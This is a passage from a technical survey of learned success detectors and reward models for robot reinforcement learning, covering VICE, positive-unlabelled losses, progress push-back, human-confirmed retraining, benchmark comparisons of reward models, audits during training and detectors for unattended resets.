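The designer also chooses whether to maximise the chance that the event happens at every step, which suits tasks such as balancing, or at least once, which suits tasks such as putting a mug on a coaster. If the event has independent probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three steps, the chance that it happens at every step is $0.1\times0.2\times0.5=0.01$, and the chance that it happens at least once is $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. In a simulated running task, the robot's average distance from its target was about the same with either choice, but its closest approach was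 0.97 with "at least once" and 2.01 with "every step".

The probabilities come from a classifier that compares success examples with the policy's own steps. Suppose each batch contains equal numbers of both. Let $p(x)$ be how often a state and action $x$ occur among the success examples, and $\pi(x)$ how often they occur among the policy's steps. If the classifier outputs $D$ for $x$, its expected loss there is proportional to

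$$-p(x)\log D-\pi(x)\log(1-D).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p(x)/D=\pi(x)/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\pi(x)}.$$

Fu and colleagues build this form into the network. The policy's probability of choosing each action is available, so they use it for $\pi$, and training has to fit only $p$. The policy's reward is then

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log p-\log\pi.$$

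The first term is higher for steps that resemble success. The second encourages the policy to keep varying its actions, which helps it explore. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trains robots without resets, leaves out the second term.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. The table gives the final distance to the goal in three simulated tasks, averaged over five runs with the "at least once" objective. The last column is for policies that received the true success signal.

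| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal and, with the fixed classifier, finished further away. VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks, probably because its probabilities rise before the robot reaches the goal, while the true signal stays at 0 until then. However, VICE needed 500 to 10,000 success examples per task.

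### When the policy starts to succeed

Step 2 labels every new image a failure, which is nearly correct while the policy almost always fails. Once the policy starts to succeed, this step also labels real successes as failures. If a share $q$ of the policy's images show success, and these look like the success examples, the formula gives an output of $1/(1+q)$ for a success.

| Share of policy images showing success | Output for a success | Log-odds reward |
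|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The reward for the same success falls as the policy improves. A perfect classifier would still give the policy an incentive to succeed, because failures don't occur among the success examples and would score lower. But it could be a poor success detector. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, it would stop detecting successes once they made up more than 11% of the policy's images.

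A real network can do worse than the formula suggests because it can separate two sets of successes by accidental differences, such as a shadow that appears only in the original photographs. Xu and Denil measured this effect in GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which compares a policy with demonstrations in much the same way. As training went on, the classifier memorised its training demonstrations instead of learning to recognise the task, so it kept accepting those demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer new ones by the same expert.

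### Asking about a few images

A person can correct some of these labels. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) extends VICE by occasionally having a person label an image from the robot's experience as a success or a failure. Training starts from about 80 success images, and the program then uses the classifier's probabilities to choose which images the person labels.

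Asking whether a high-scoring image shows success exposes an exploit if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, it adds a success that may look different from the original examples and would otherwise have counted as a failure.

A real robot learned three tasks from camera images with this method:

| Task | Questions | Practice time |
|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | slightly over 1 hour |
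| Drape a cloth over a box | under 75 | under 4 hours |
| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | under 75 | under 4 hours |

Answering 75 questions at ten seconds each takes twelve and a half minutes, much less than labelling every attempt. The policies also learned behaviour that would be hard to specify by hand. The robot usually put the book in the nearest empty slot, since any empty slot counted as success. On the cloth task, a policy rewarded for moving the gripper towards a target position failed because it moved in a straight line.

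According to Singh, using the policy's own images as failure examples prevents exploitation. The questions mainly reduce the number of success images that VICE needs, from thousands to about 80. Their usefulness also depends on the program choosing informative images. If it asks only about the highest-scoring images, it won't ask about an exploit that receives a middling score.

### Making the classifier's job harder

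Early in training, it is far easier to tell the policy's images from the success images than to do the task. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that an accurate classifier then gives a sparse reward, because it outputs almost 0 for every image that doesn't show success.

Two forms of regularisation, which limits how sharply a network can separate its training examples, reduce this problem. Mixup trains the classifier on blends. An image made of 70% success photograph and 30% policy image gets a label of 0.7, so the output has to change gradually between the two. A gradient penalty acts on the slope directly. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives it as

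$$\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-k\big)^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is a blend of a success example and a policy example, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $k$ is usually 0 or 1. With $k=0$, the penalty grows whenever a small change in the image would change the output a lot.

*REBOOT* (2023), a method for training robot hands, found that both techniques were essential for keeping VICE stable on images and also made the reward smoother. It trains the classifier on batches with equal numbers of success images and policy images, because the growing number of policy images would otherwise bias the classifier towards failure.

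Regularisation reduces the effect of the wrong labels but does not correct them. Too much could also make the detector worse at a distinction the task depends on, such as whether a plug is fully inserted or a millimetre short.

### Treating the policy's images as unlabelled

Xu and Denil changed what the labels mean. They treat the policy's images as an unlabelled mixture in which a share $\eta$ are successes and the rest failures. If the classifier counts them all as failures, its average loss is

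$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log(1-D)]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

The first term on the right is the unfair part, a penalty for giving real successes a high score. Nobody knows which policy images are successes, but the success examples can stand in for them. Subtracting that term leaves a loss that needs no labelled failures:

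$$L=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Suppose 30% of the policy's images are successes, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures. Labeling every policy image a failure gives an average loss of $0.3\times2.30+0.7\times0.105$, or about 0.76. The subtraction removes the 0.69 that comes from the successes and leaves 0.07, the loss from the real failures.

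A large network can memorise the success examples, which makes the subtracted term very large and the total negative. Xu and Denil therefore set a minimum value for the difference between the last two terms.

In simulation, they compared this loss with a heavily regularised version of GAIL. On lifting, policies trained with the new loss learned faster and reached nearly expert performance. On stacking, their performance was much better but still imperfect. They also used the same kind of classifier to set a separate reward model's reward to 0 whenever the image looked unlike that model's training data. This check cut off the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. With this check, policies for lifting did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

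The weak point is $\eta$, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose the value by trial. The classifier rejected everything when the value was low and accepted everything when it was high. The best value on the lifting task was 0.5, which *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses throughout. The derivation also assumes that the policy's successes look like the examples. If every example shows a cup on the left shelf and the robot learns to put it on the right shelf, the subtraction doesn't stop the classifier from learning to reject those successes.

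### Pushing back progress scores

The same loop can retrain a progress estimator. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on expert videos to estimate progress from the first, current and goal images. The model returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance, and the reward is $\mu$ minus a penalty for uncertainty.

While the policy practises, the model continues training on two kinds of data. Expert images keep their time-based labels. For the policy's images, the target is 0.9 times the model's current estimate. Ayalew and colleagues call this method push-back. An exploit with a score of 0.80 gets a target of 0.72, and after ten such reductions its score is 0.28.

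An image that occurs in both kinds of data gets two targets, the expert label $y$ and $0.9\mu$, where $\mu$ is the current score. If the targets have equal weight, the score settles where $\mu=(y+0.9\mu)/2$, which gives $\mu\approx0.91y$. Under these simplified conditions, a successful policy loses only about 9% of its score, whereas VICE's output for a success can fall to 0.5.

On six simulated tasks, PROGRESSOR outperformed three other learned rewards in most cases. Push-back helped most with opening a door and hammering. On the easiest task, reaching a position, the policy succeeded early and then got worse, but it declined less without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model kept penalising behaviour already close to the expert's. Stopping push-back once the policy succeeds reliably might prevent this, but they did not test it.

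They used push-back only in simulation. On a real UR5 arm, they used a frozen version of the model to weight the actions in recorded demonstrations, half of which were failures. The resulting policies did better than those trained with weights from VIP or R3M, but the experiment did not test retraining on hardware. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a similar form of push-back, with a target of zero progress and high uncertainty.

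### EvoHIL: learning only from confirmations

Using the detector to label new images takes the least human effort, but it can reinforce the detector's mistakes. Suppose a person provides 200 success images and the detector adds 100 more, 40 of which show the wrong drawer open. Wrong-drawer images now make up 13% of the positives. The retrained detector scores such images higher, so the policy opens the wrong drawer more often and the next batch contains more wrong-drawer images.

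*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that blocks this route. It builds on HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot and sometimes takes over. Only images that the operator confirms as successes become positive examples. Every other image is a provisional negative example, even if the classifier has just rewarded it.

The classifier gives a reward when its output exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row. Zhang and colleagues accept a retrained version only if its balanced accuracy on held-out images is above 92%. They then move the current classifier's weights one tenth of the way towards the retrained ones. After ten accepted updates, the original weights still contribute about 35%. These small updates keep the reward from changing suddenly, but they may also let a newly discovered exploit continue to earn reward for a while.

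Unlike the basic loop, EvoHIL does not recompute stored rewards, so the value function learns from a stable history, but any false rewards in that history remain. Recomputing would remove them but would change the value function's targets with every update. I find it hard to say which is better in general, but I would recompute for a classifier with a serious exploit.

The operator's silence is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues write the chance of a confirmation $C$ for an image $o$ as

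$$\Pr(C=1\mid o)=q(o)\,\Pr(Y=1\mid o),$$

where $Y=1$ means real success and $q(o)$ is the chance that the operator confirms it. Suppose one camera view shows success 90% of the time but the operator confirms only 20% of those successes. Another shows success 40% of the time and the operator confirms 80%. The confirmation rates are 18% and 32%, so the classifier would learn the wrong order. Successes that the classifier detects first may also go unconfirmed and become negatives, so operators should confirm those too.

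Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice while an SO-101 arm learned to push candy. The retrained classifier's agreement with the operator's confirmations fell after each change, then recovered to about 96%. The original classifier's agreement fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. On a longer task, stowing a medicine box, the retrained classifier finished at about 91% and the original at about 40%. Each task was run only once, and the percentages measure agreement with the kind of labels used in training, not accuracy in detecting success.

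Success rates under changed lighting are more informative:

| System | Push candy | Stow medicine box |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20% | 15% |
| EvoHIL with a fixed classifier | 70% | 47% |
| Full EvoHIL | 93% | 73% |

Each figure comes from one selected policy and 30 to 60 trials. Retraining the classifier accounts for 23 and 26 points, but most of the improvement over HIL-SERL comes from EvoHIL's other parts, which include smoother actions and extra training on artificially relit recordings. EvoHIL also requires an operator to keep watching during training.

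### Real failures for general-purpose models

General-purpose reward models have the same gap in their training data, on a larger scale. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that public robot datasets contain too few real failures because projects that train policies by imitation filter them out. They tested ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine on pairs of real attempts that people had ranked, where guessing would be right half the time.

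| Task type | Pairs ranked as people ranked them |
|---|---|
| Pick and place | 72–77% |
| Reorient an object, or pour | low to mid 60s |
| Use a tool | 52–62% |

The models gave high scores to attempts that made visible progress in an unacceptable way. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and all three models gave high scores even though the lid hit the bowl. In another, ReWiND and GVL kept raising the score while nuts spilled outside the plate. Some of the disagreement with people may arise because Tian and colleagues added up the scores of all frames, which can favour longer attempts.

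They then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, the prompt also had to include a score for each moment of the failed attempt, which raised accuracy by about 10%.

Instead of labelling those moments by hand, Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human ranking, and used the scores of the worse attempt. This is a form of learning from the model's own scores, filtered by human judgement.

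Tian and colleagues respond to several objections. The web data used to train vision-language models already includes accidents, but those examples rarely show which robot behaviour people would penalise. Cameras miss forces and touch, but people judged the same videos without that information. Estimating a model's uncertainty could help, but calibrating its false-positive rate is very difficult without examples of failures. Hand-written rules are easier to check but have been hard to extend to open-ended settings.

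The results support using real failures as examples in a prompt, but Tian and colleagues did not retrain a reward model or train a policy with the improved scores. Robometer still rewarded opening the wrong drawer even though its training included recorded failures, so the failures need to include the mistakes that the policy being trained is likely to make. A laboratory that runs the retraining loop collects these mistakes anyway and can keep them for the next detector, with a person labeling at least some of them.

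## Testing a reward model before and during training

A retrained detector can be worse than the one it replaces, and a general-purpose model that works in one laboratory can fail in another. To check for these problems, a laboratory compares the model's outputs with outcomes labelled by a person or a simulator. A model can do well on one of several measures of agreement and still give poor rewards.

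### Forty attempts and two thresholds

*VLAW* based its threshold of 0.8 on 40 hand-labelled attempts, of which 22 were successes and 18 were failures. The table compares this threshold with the vision-language model's plain yes-or-no answers.

| | Yes-or-no answer | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |
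| Accuracy | 62.5% | 65% |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| Recall | 68% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 11% |

The threshold removes six false positives but adds five false negatives, so accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, barely changes. The trade-off is visible in precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall, the share of real successes that the detector accepts.

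Precision also drops when successes are rare. At a 5% success rate, the same error rates would give 7% precision with the yes-or-no answer and 18% with the threshold.

The threshold suited *VLAW*'s purpose. Its policy imitated accepted attempts, most of them generated by a video model that produced 500 for each of five groups of tasks. Suppose 46% of each 500 succeeded, which was the starting policy's success rate on the real robot. At the error rates in the table, the yes-or-no answer would keep 277 attempts, 43% of them failures, while the threshold would keep about 135, 22% of them failures. The threshold would also discard about half the successes, but this matters little when more attempts are easy to generate.

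Forty attempts are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. With 2 false positives in 18 failed attempts, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failed attempts with no false positives.

To set a threshold, a designer can score a set of labelled attempts, decide how many false positives are tolerable, and pick the lowest threshold that meets that limit. The designer should then check the threshold on a second set of attempts. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a threshold without suitable data in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They trained small classifiers on ten demonstrations each and chose a threshold of 0.9 using those same demonstrations. Almost no new attempt passed, so they lowered it to 0.5. Policies trained on the resulting success labels got worse, with average success falling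 from 43.4% to 31.7% in one setting.

### What the other measures leave out

AUROC avoids the choice of a threshold, but easy failures can hide a serious weakness, as they did with Robometer on the drawer task.

Mean error can similarly hide a model's failures on rare events. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with every mistake marked frame by frame. The 18 mistakes in the parcel recordings cover 461 of about 584,000 labelled frames. A progress model could miss all of them and its mean error would barely change. The bottle recordings are a better test because they contain 400 mistakes, covering about 3% of the labelled frames. Even there, the exact error depends on a convention, because a formula sets how far the correct progress score falls during a mistake.

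Rank agreement, such as Kendall's τ, suits the choice between finished attempts, but it ignores everything before the end.

Value-order correlation (VOC) has the opposite weakness, because a model can score perfectly while ignoring the video. In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues measured the VOC of a clock, a program that returns the elapsed time as its progress score. The clock scored 1.000, higher than every real model they tested. Its Kendall's τ was 0 because it gives every finished attempt the same score.

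### RRM-Bench-1K

The clock was a control in RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published with the survey in November 2026. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task. A program turned these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot undoes a completed part.

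The benchmark concentrates on four contrasts that ordinary recordings rarely contain or label:

- Motion without effect, such as pressing a switch that does not flip.
- A wrong object or place, such as putting a product in the wrong basket.
- An achievement later lost, such as shelving a book and then knocking over the shelf.
- A hidden view, in which the camera does not show what decides the outcome.

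The 27 evaluators are 19 versions of specialised reward models, seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for fixed answers. The general-purpose models received frames taken one second apart, either all of a video's frames at once or two neighbouring frames at a time.

### Choosing among finished attempts

The best models were good at comparing finished attempts. Liang and colleagues tested on 28 tasks whether each model gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 85% of cases, while Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, both did so in 75%. Random choice would have been right 44% of the time.

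Filtering attempts by their final scores also worked. Overall, 47% of attempts were fully complete. Among the tenth of attempts that each model scored highest, the share was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A harder test used 34 failed attempts in which the robot moved without effect, or acted on the wrong object or in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these each model scored at least as high as a typical complete attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model.

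TOPReward also chose the most complete attempt only 38% of the time. That is below chance by fewer than two tasks, so it seems to have done no better than guessing. But Chen and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.939 for TOPReward with the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

The two tests used different scores. Chen and colleagues' success detector combined two comparisons, "True" against "False" and "Yes" against "No". Liang and colleagues used TOPReward's progress score, which is the log-probability of one answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling each video separately would erase the differences between videos. A failed attempt whose probability rises from 1% to 3% would end at 1, just like a success that rises to 90%.

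The attempts also differed. Chen and colleagues used AUROC to compare successes with failures across tasks, while the benchmark compared attempts at the same task, some of them partly complete. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but anyone using TOPReward to judge finished attempts should start with the detector rather than the progress score.

### Lost progress

To test how well models score progress during an attempt, Liang and colleagues used one-second intervals in which the true state of the task changed. The state improved in 15,679 intervals and got worse in 1,702. A program that always answers "better" would be right 90.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, so accuracy is not a useful measure. The last column below instead gives the F1 score for detecting intervals in which the state got worse. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector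 scores 1. The two general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received whole videos.

| Model | VOC | Kendall's τ | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
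| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Even GPT-6.1 Sol detected only a quarter of the falls, although 74% of its detections were correct. When it compared two frames at a time, it detected 36% of the falls, but only a third of its detections were correct. RoboReward's score stayed the same in 73% of the intervals, probably because a five-grade scale is too coarse to show most changes.

General-purpose models were much better at recognising drops than wrong placements. They detected at most 35% of wrong placements from pairs of frames and at most 6% from whole videos. No specialised model detected more than half. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

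Robometer detected 55% of the times a robot lost something it had already achieved, VLAC-Cut detected 15%, and RoboReward detected none. These figures come from only seven attempts. In one of them, a robot returning books to a shelf knocked the shelf over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine models gave this attempt. Five models' scores dropped almost to zero, but two models' scores ended higher than before the shelf fell.

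### When the camera does not show the outcome

Hiding the decisive evidence made 24 of 26 models worse at judging the direction of progress. Liang and colleagues also ran a stricter test with 22 videos that showed none of the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the intervals when comparing two frames at a time.

None of the models, as tested, could report that it could not see the outcome. For the general-purpose models, this was partly because the prompt for pairs of frames allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models received whole videos, they mostly kept their scores flat, which is sensible, but a flat score could also mean that the robot is stuck. A laboratory that queries a general-purpose model could add "cannot tell" to the allowed answers, then check whether the model uses it on deliberately obscured videos.

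### Does a lower error lead to better learning?

Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. They measured the mean error of an untuned reward model and several stages of its fine-tuning on unseen attempts at three tasks, then trained policies with each version until learning levelled off. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policies' performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in performance.

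The setting made this result more likely, because the reward models were versions of one model that differed mainly in how much training they had received, and the test attempts came from the tasks that the policies then practised. On the real robot, the more accurate model again led to better policies, but that comparison included only two models.

A reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark is a weaker guide to how well it will train a policy. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of 22 models on its own benchmark, yet policies trained with it on the drawer task opened the wrong drawer more often. One possible explanation is that a high average error reliably identifies a poor reward model, but among fairly accurate models, where the remaining errors fall matters more than the average. A benchmark can narrow the choice of model, but the final test should use attempts by the policy that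 will be trained and report each kind of failure separately.

### Asking more than once

The simplest protection against an isolated error is to require several positive frames in a row before declaring success. If a detector wrongly passes 1% of frames and its errors are independent, a failed attempt of 200 frames has an 87% chance of at least one false success. Requiring two consecutive positive frames cuts that chance to about 2%, and requiring three cuts it to about 0.02%.

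In practice, a success detector's errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so the number of consecutive positive frames required to declare success should be longer than the false alarms the detector produces on recorded failures.

A program can also ask a vision-language model the same question several times. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL five times about each video and required at least four answers of "success". If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being "success", the attempt passes 34% of the time. At 90%, it passes 92% of the time. The vote works much like a threshold of about 0.7 on the model's probability, and it works even when a commercial service does not return that probability. It cannot correct a consistent mistake, so a failure that the model labels a success 95% of the time will pass 98% of the time.

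Their attempts took place in a video generator, so they could further check each apparent success by generating the video again with the same actions but different random noise. They discarded the attempt if the second verdict was "failure". This raised the policies' average success rate from 49.4% to 52.3% in one setting and from 54.5% to 57.1% in another. A robot cannot repeat a physical attempt exactly, but other cameras can provide a second view of it.

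Extra cameras helped several models in RRM-Bench-1K. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments, its F1 for falls rose from 0.348 with one camera to 0.514 with three. Robo-Dopamine and SOLE-R1 did better with an obscured main view plus other cameras than with a clear main view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may come from its design, since it takes three images as input and the single-camera test gave it the same image three times.

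How the views were combined also mattered. Flora-Rewarder, which receives them tiled into one image, did not improve. When general-purpose models received whole videos, a majority vote over separate judgements of each camera worked better than sending all the views together. Liang and colleagues also found that changing which camera came first altered the models' answers more than rerunning the models did. A laboratory that moves or reorders its cameras should therefore repeat its tests.

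### Auditing during training

A person can catch errors that appear only during training by regularly checking a random sample of recent attempts. The sample should include both attempts the detector accepted and attempts it rejected.

Suppose the detector has accepted 300 of the last 1,000 attempts, and a person reviews 30 accepted and 30 rejected ones. Six of the accepted attempts turn out to be failures, and three of the rejected ones turn out to be successes. Scaling up gives these estimates:

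| | Number | Share wrong in sample | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| Rejected | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 310 |

The detector's reported success rate of 30% is almost exactly right because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. However, the success rate alone doesn't show that a fifth of the rewards went to failed attempts.

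At ten seconds per verdict, the audit takes ten minutes. It is good at finding large problems. If 20% of accepted attempts are false, the chance that a sample of 30 contains none of them is about 0.1%. If only 5% are false, that chance is 21%, so a clean audit does not rule out an exploit that has just begun to spread. Also reviewing a few of the highest-scoring attempts can find such an exploit sooner, but those attempts must be excluded from the estimates because they are not a random sample.

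The reviewer should record what went wrong in each false positive, because six attempts involving the same wrong drawer are more worrying than six unrelated mistakes. The labels can then help retrain the detector, as long as the next audit uses new attempts.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Liang and colleagues argue that a score must be more reliable the harder a system optimises against it. Filtering recorded data is the least demanding use. The detector needs high precision, but low recall is acceptable if there are plenty of attempts. Several current models meet this standard on RRM-Bench-1K, and the same tradeoff made *VLAW*'s threshold a reasonable choice.

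Stopping an attempt early requires correct judgements at every moment. VLAC-Cut had the lowest false-alarm rate among the specialised models, apart from RoboReward, whose score rarely changes. Even so, VLAC-Cut's score fell in 7.6% of the intervals in which the task was advancing. If a program stopped the robot at the first fall, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt 91% of faultless 30-second attempts. A stopping rule should therefore wait for a sustained or large drop in the score. GPT-6.1 Sol raised fewer false alarms when it received whole videos, but these include later frames that are not available during an attempt.

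Serving as the reward is the most demanding use of a model, because the policy's behaviour shifts towards whatever the model overrates. No model handled all four contrasts in RRM-Bench-1K, but an imperfect model can still be useful as a reward. Robometer has an F1 of only 0.214 for falls, yet practice with it raised a real arm's success from 20% to 85% on a short task. The benchmark involved no policy training, so its results cannot be used to determine how reliable a model must be for a given task. For a new task, it would be sensible to check the starting policy's failures by type, as Luo and colleagues did, and then start with a short training run and frequent audits.

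## Detecting success and reset states when the robot trains unattended

A success detector can replace the person who judges each attempt, but somebody still has to close the drawer before the robot can practise opening it again. If the robot trains alone, it has to restore the scene itself, and a program has to make three judgements that a person in the room would make at a glance:

- Is the task done? The answer sets the reward and usually ends the attempt.
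- Is the scene ready for another attempt? A drawer that is still half open is a poor start for practice at opening it.
- Is the scene stuck? If a mug has rolled off the table, further attempts are useless until a person picks it up.

Most unattended systems alternate between two policies. For example, a forward policy tries to open a drawer, and a success detector checks whether it is open. A backward policy then tries to close the drawer, and a reset detector checks whether it is closed. Each detector's output serves as the reward for the policy that has just acted, and often determines what the robot does next.

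### How one error reaches the next attempt

Suppose each detector is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent. Each cycle needs one verdict on the attempt and one on the reset, so 20 cycles need 40 verdicts. The chance that all 40 are right is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. If a cycle takes a minute, a 12-hour night has 720 cycles, and a 50% chance of no errors would require detectors that are wrong only about once in 2,000 verdicts. HIL-SERL's classifiers, with accuracies of 95% to 99%, are far from that. An unattended loop will therefore contain errors, so it matters a lot whether the scene recovers from them.

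A false success can lead both the forward and backward policies to learn from undeserved rewards. For example, if the gripper slips off the handle but the detector reports an open drawer, the forward policy receives a reward for failing. The backward policy then starts with the drawer already shut, so it receives a reward for doing nothing when the reset detector correctly reports a closed drawer. The next attempt still starts normally.

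In a drawer-opening task, a false reset occurs when the backward policy leaves the drawer open and the reset detector accepts this as a reset. The forward policy then starts with an open drawer and can collect its reward without moving. This is usually more harmful than a false success, because it affects the forward policy, which is the one the laboratory wants to use.

False negatives do less damage than false positives. If the detector misses a success, the forward policy gets no reward for it, but the drawer is still where the backward policy needs it. If the detector misses a reset, the robot repeats a reset that has already worked, and several misses in a row may trigger an unnecessary request for human help.

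Training can recover from these errors with a drawer because the drawer can only slide in and out. If a detector marks an attempt as successful when a mug has fallen behind the cabinet, the backward policy can't retrieve the mug, and every later attempt will fail until somebody notices. Two simple checks catch some of the errors. The program can compare images from before and after each attempt and give a reward only if something changed. It can also run both detectors at every handover and flag an error if both report success, since a drawer can't be fully open and fully shut at once.

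### Practising without a reset verdict

R3L, the system in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, has no reset detector, because it treats every state as an acceptable start. It alternates between a task policy and a perturbation policy, running each for a fixed number of steps. The perturbation policy earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so it tends to leave the object somewhere new.

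In simulation, a robot hand trained without resets or perturbations learned to bring an object close to its goal and then stayed there. Its training error was low, but the policy did badly from other starting positions. Manual resets also vary the positions the policy practises from, and the perturbation policy replaces that variety.

Removing resets makes learning harder. Given exact object positions and the true reward, the simulated hand needed about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without. When it learned from camera images, it needed 800,000 steps with resets and never reached the target without them. R3L therefore also compresses the images before learning from them on the harder simulated task.

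In the real-world tests, a three-fingered hand practised turning a valve and sliding beads along a rod. A person first collected 200 images of each finished task, which took under an hour, and then left the hand to train alone, with a version of VICE providing the reward. One task took 5 hours and the other 17, after which the policies succeeded from nearly all of the eight starting positions tested. The objects had no sensors, so the researchers couldn't measure the true success rate during training. Instead, they saved policies at intervals and tested them afterwards.

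Seeking unfamiliar states works less well in a large workspace, where the robot can drift far from useful states. MEDAL++, the method in *Self-Improving Robots*, gives the backward policy a more specific target. A person records 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it. The last few frames of the forward demonstrations are the positive examples for the forward policy's classifier. The remaining frames, optionally with the final frames of the backward demonstrations, are the positive examples for the backward policy's classifier. The backward policy can earn reward by returning to any point along the demonstrator's path, so the forward policy practises from a mixture of easy and hard starts.

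Both classifiers supply only rewards. The program switches between the policies after a fixed number of steps, so a misclassification can't stop the loop or start a reset too early. However, the robot wastes time when it finishes early, and its attempts are interrupted when it is slow.

A Franka arm trained for 10 to 30 hours on each of four tasks. The table compares the best policy from this practice with the best policy that only imitated the forward demonstrations, over 50 trials each.

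| Task | Imitation | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang cloth on hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover bowl with cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The cube result shows the benefit of varied starting positions most clearly. All the forward demonstrations began from a narrow set of positions, but unattended practice left the cube in many others. The policies also learned to try again after a missed grasp. However, the robot sometimes got stuck in a state it could have left, because it never tried the right actions. A person then had to reset the scene to keep the training data varied.

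### RoboFuME: letting the verdict end the attempt

*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboFuME, which used one policy for both the task and the reset and changed its instruction when switching between them. The policy was first trained on about 1,000 recordings from a public dataset, plus 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of the reset. The robot then practised for 30,000 steps, which took two to four hours.

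To provide the reward, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, to answer questions such as whether a cabbage was in the sink. They used the last three frames of each demonstration as examples of success, and all earlier frames plus fewer than 20 recordings of failed attempts as examples of failure. A "yes" gave the reward, ended the attempt and switched the instruction. If no "yes" came within 150 steps, the program switched the instruction anyway, so a missed success could not keep the robot on the same instruction indefinitely.

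Practice improved the policy on all five tasks. Success at putting a lid on a pot rose from 40% to 95%, and the share of sweets swept to the top of a tray rose from 47% to 66%. For the other three tasks, Yang and colleagues also compared the model's verdicts during practice with a hand-written test of success:

| | Cover cube with cloth | Fold cloth | Move pot to rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before → after practice | 60% → 80% | 70% → 85% | 35% → 55% |
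| False-positive rate | 6.3% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| False-negative rate | 80.9% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| Precision | 15.3% | 92.0% | 24.3% |

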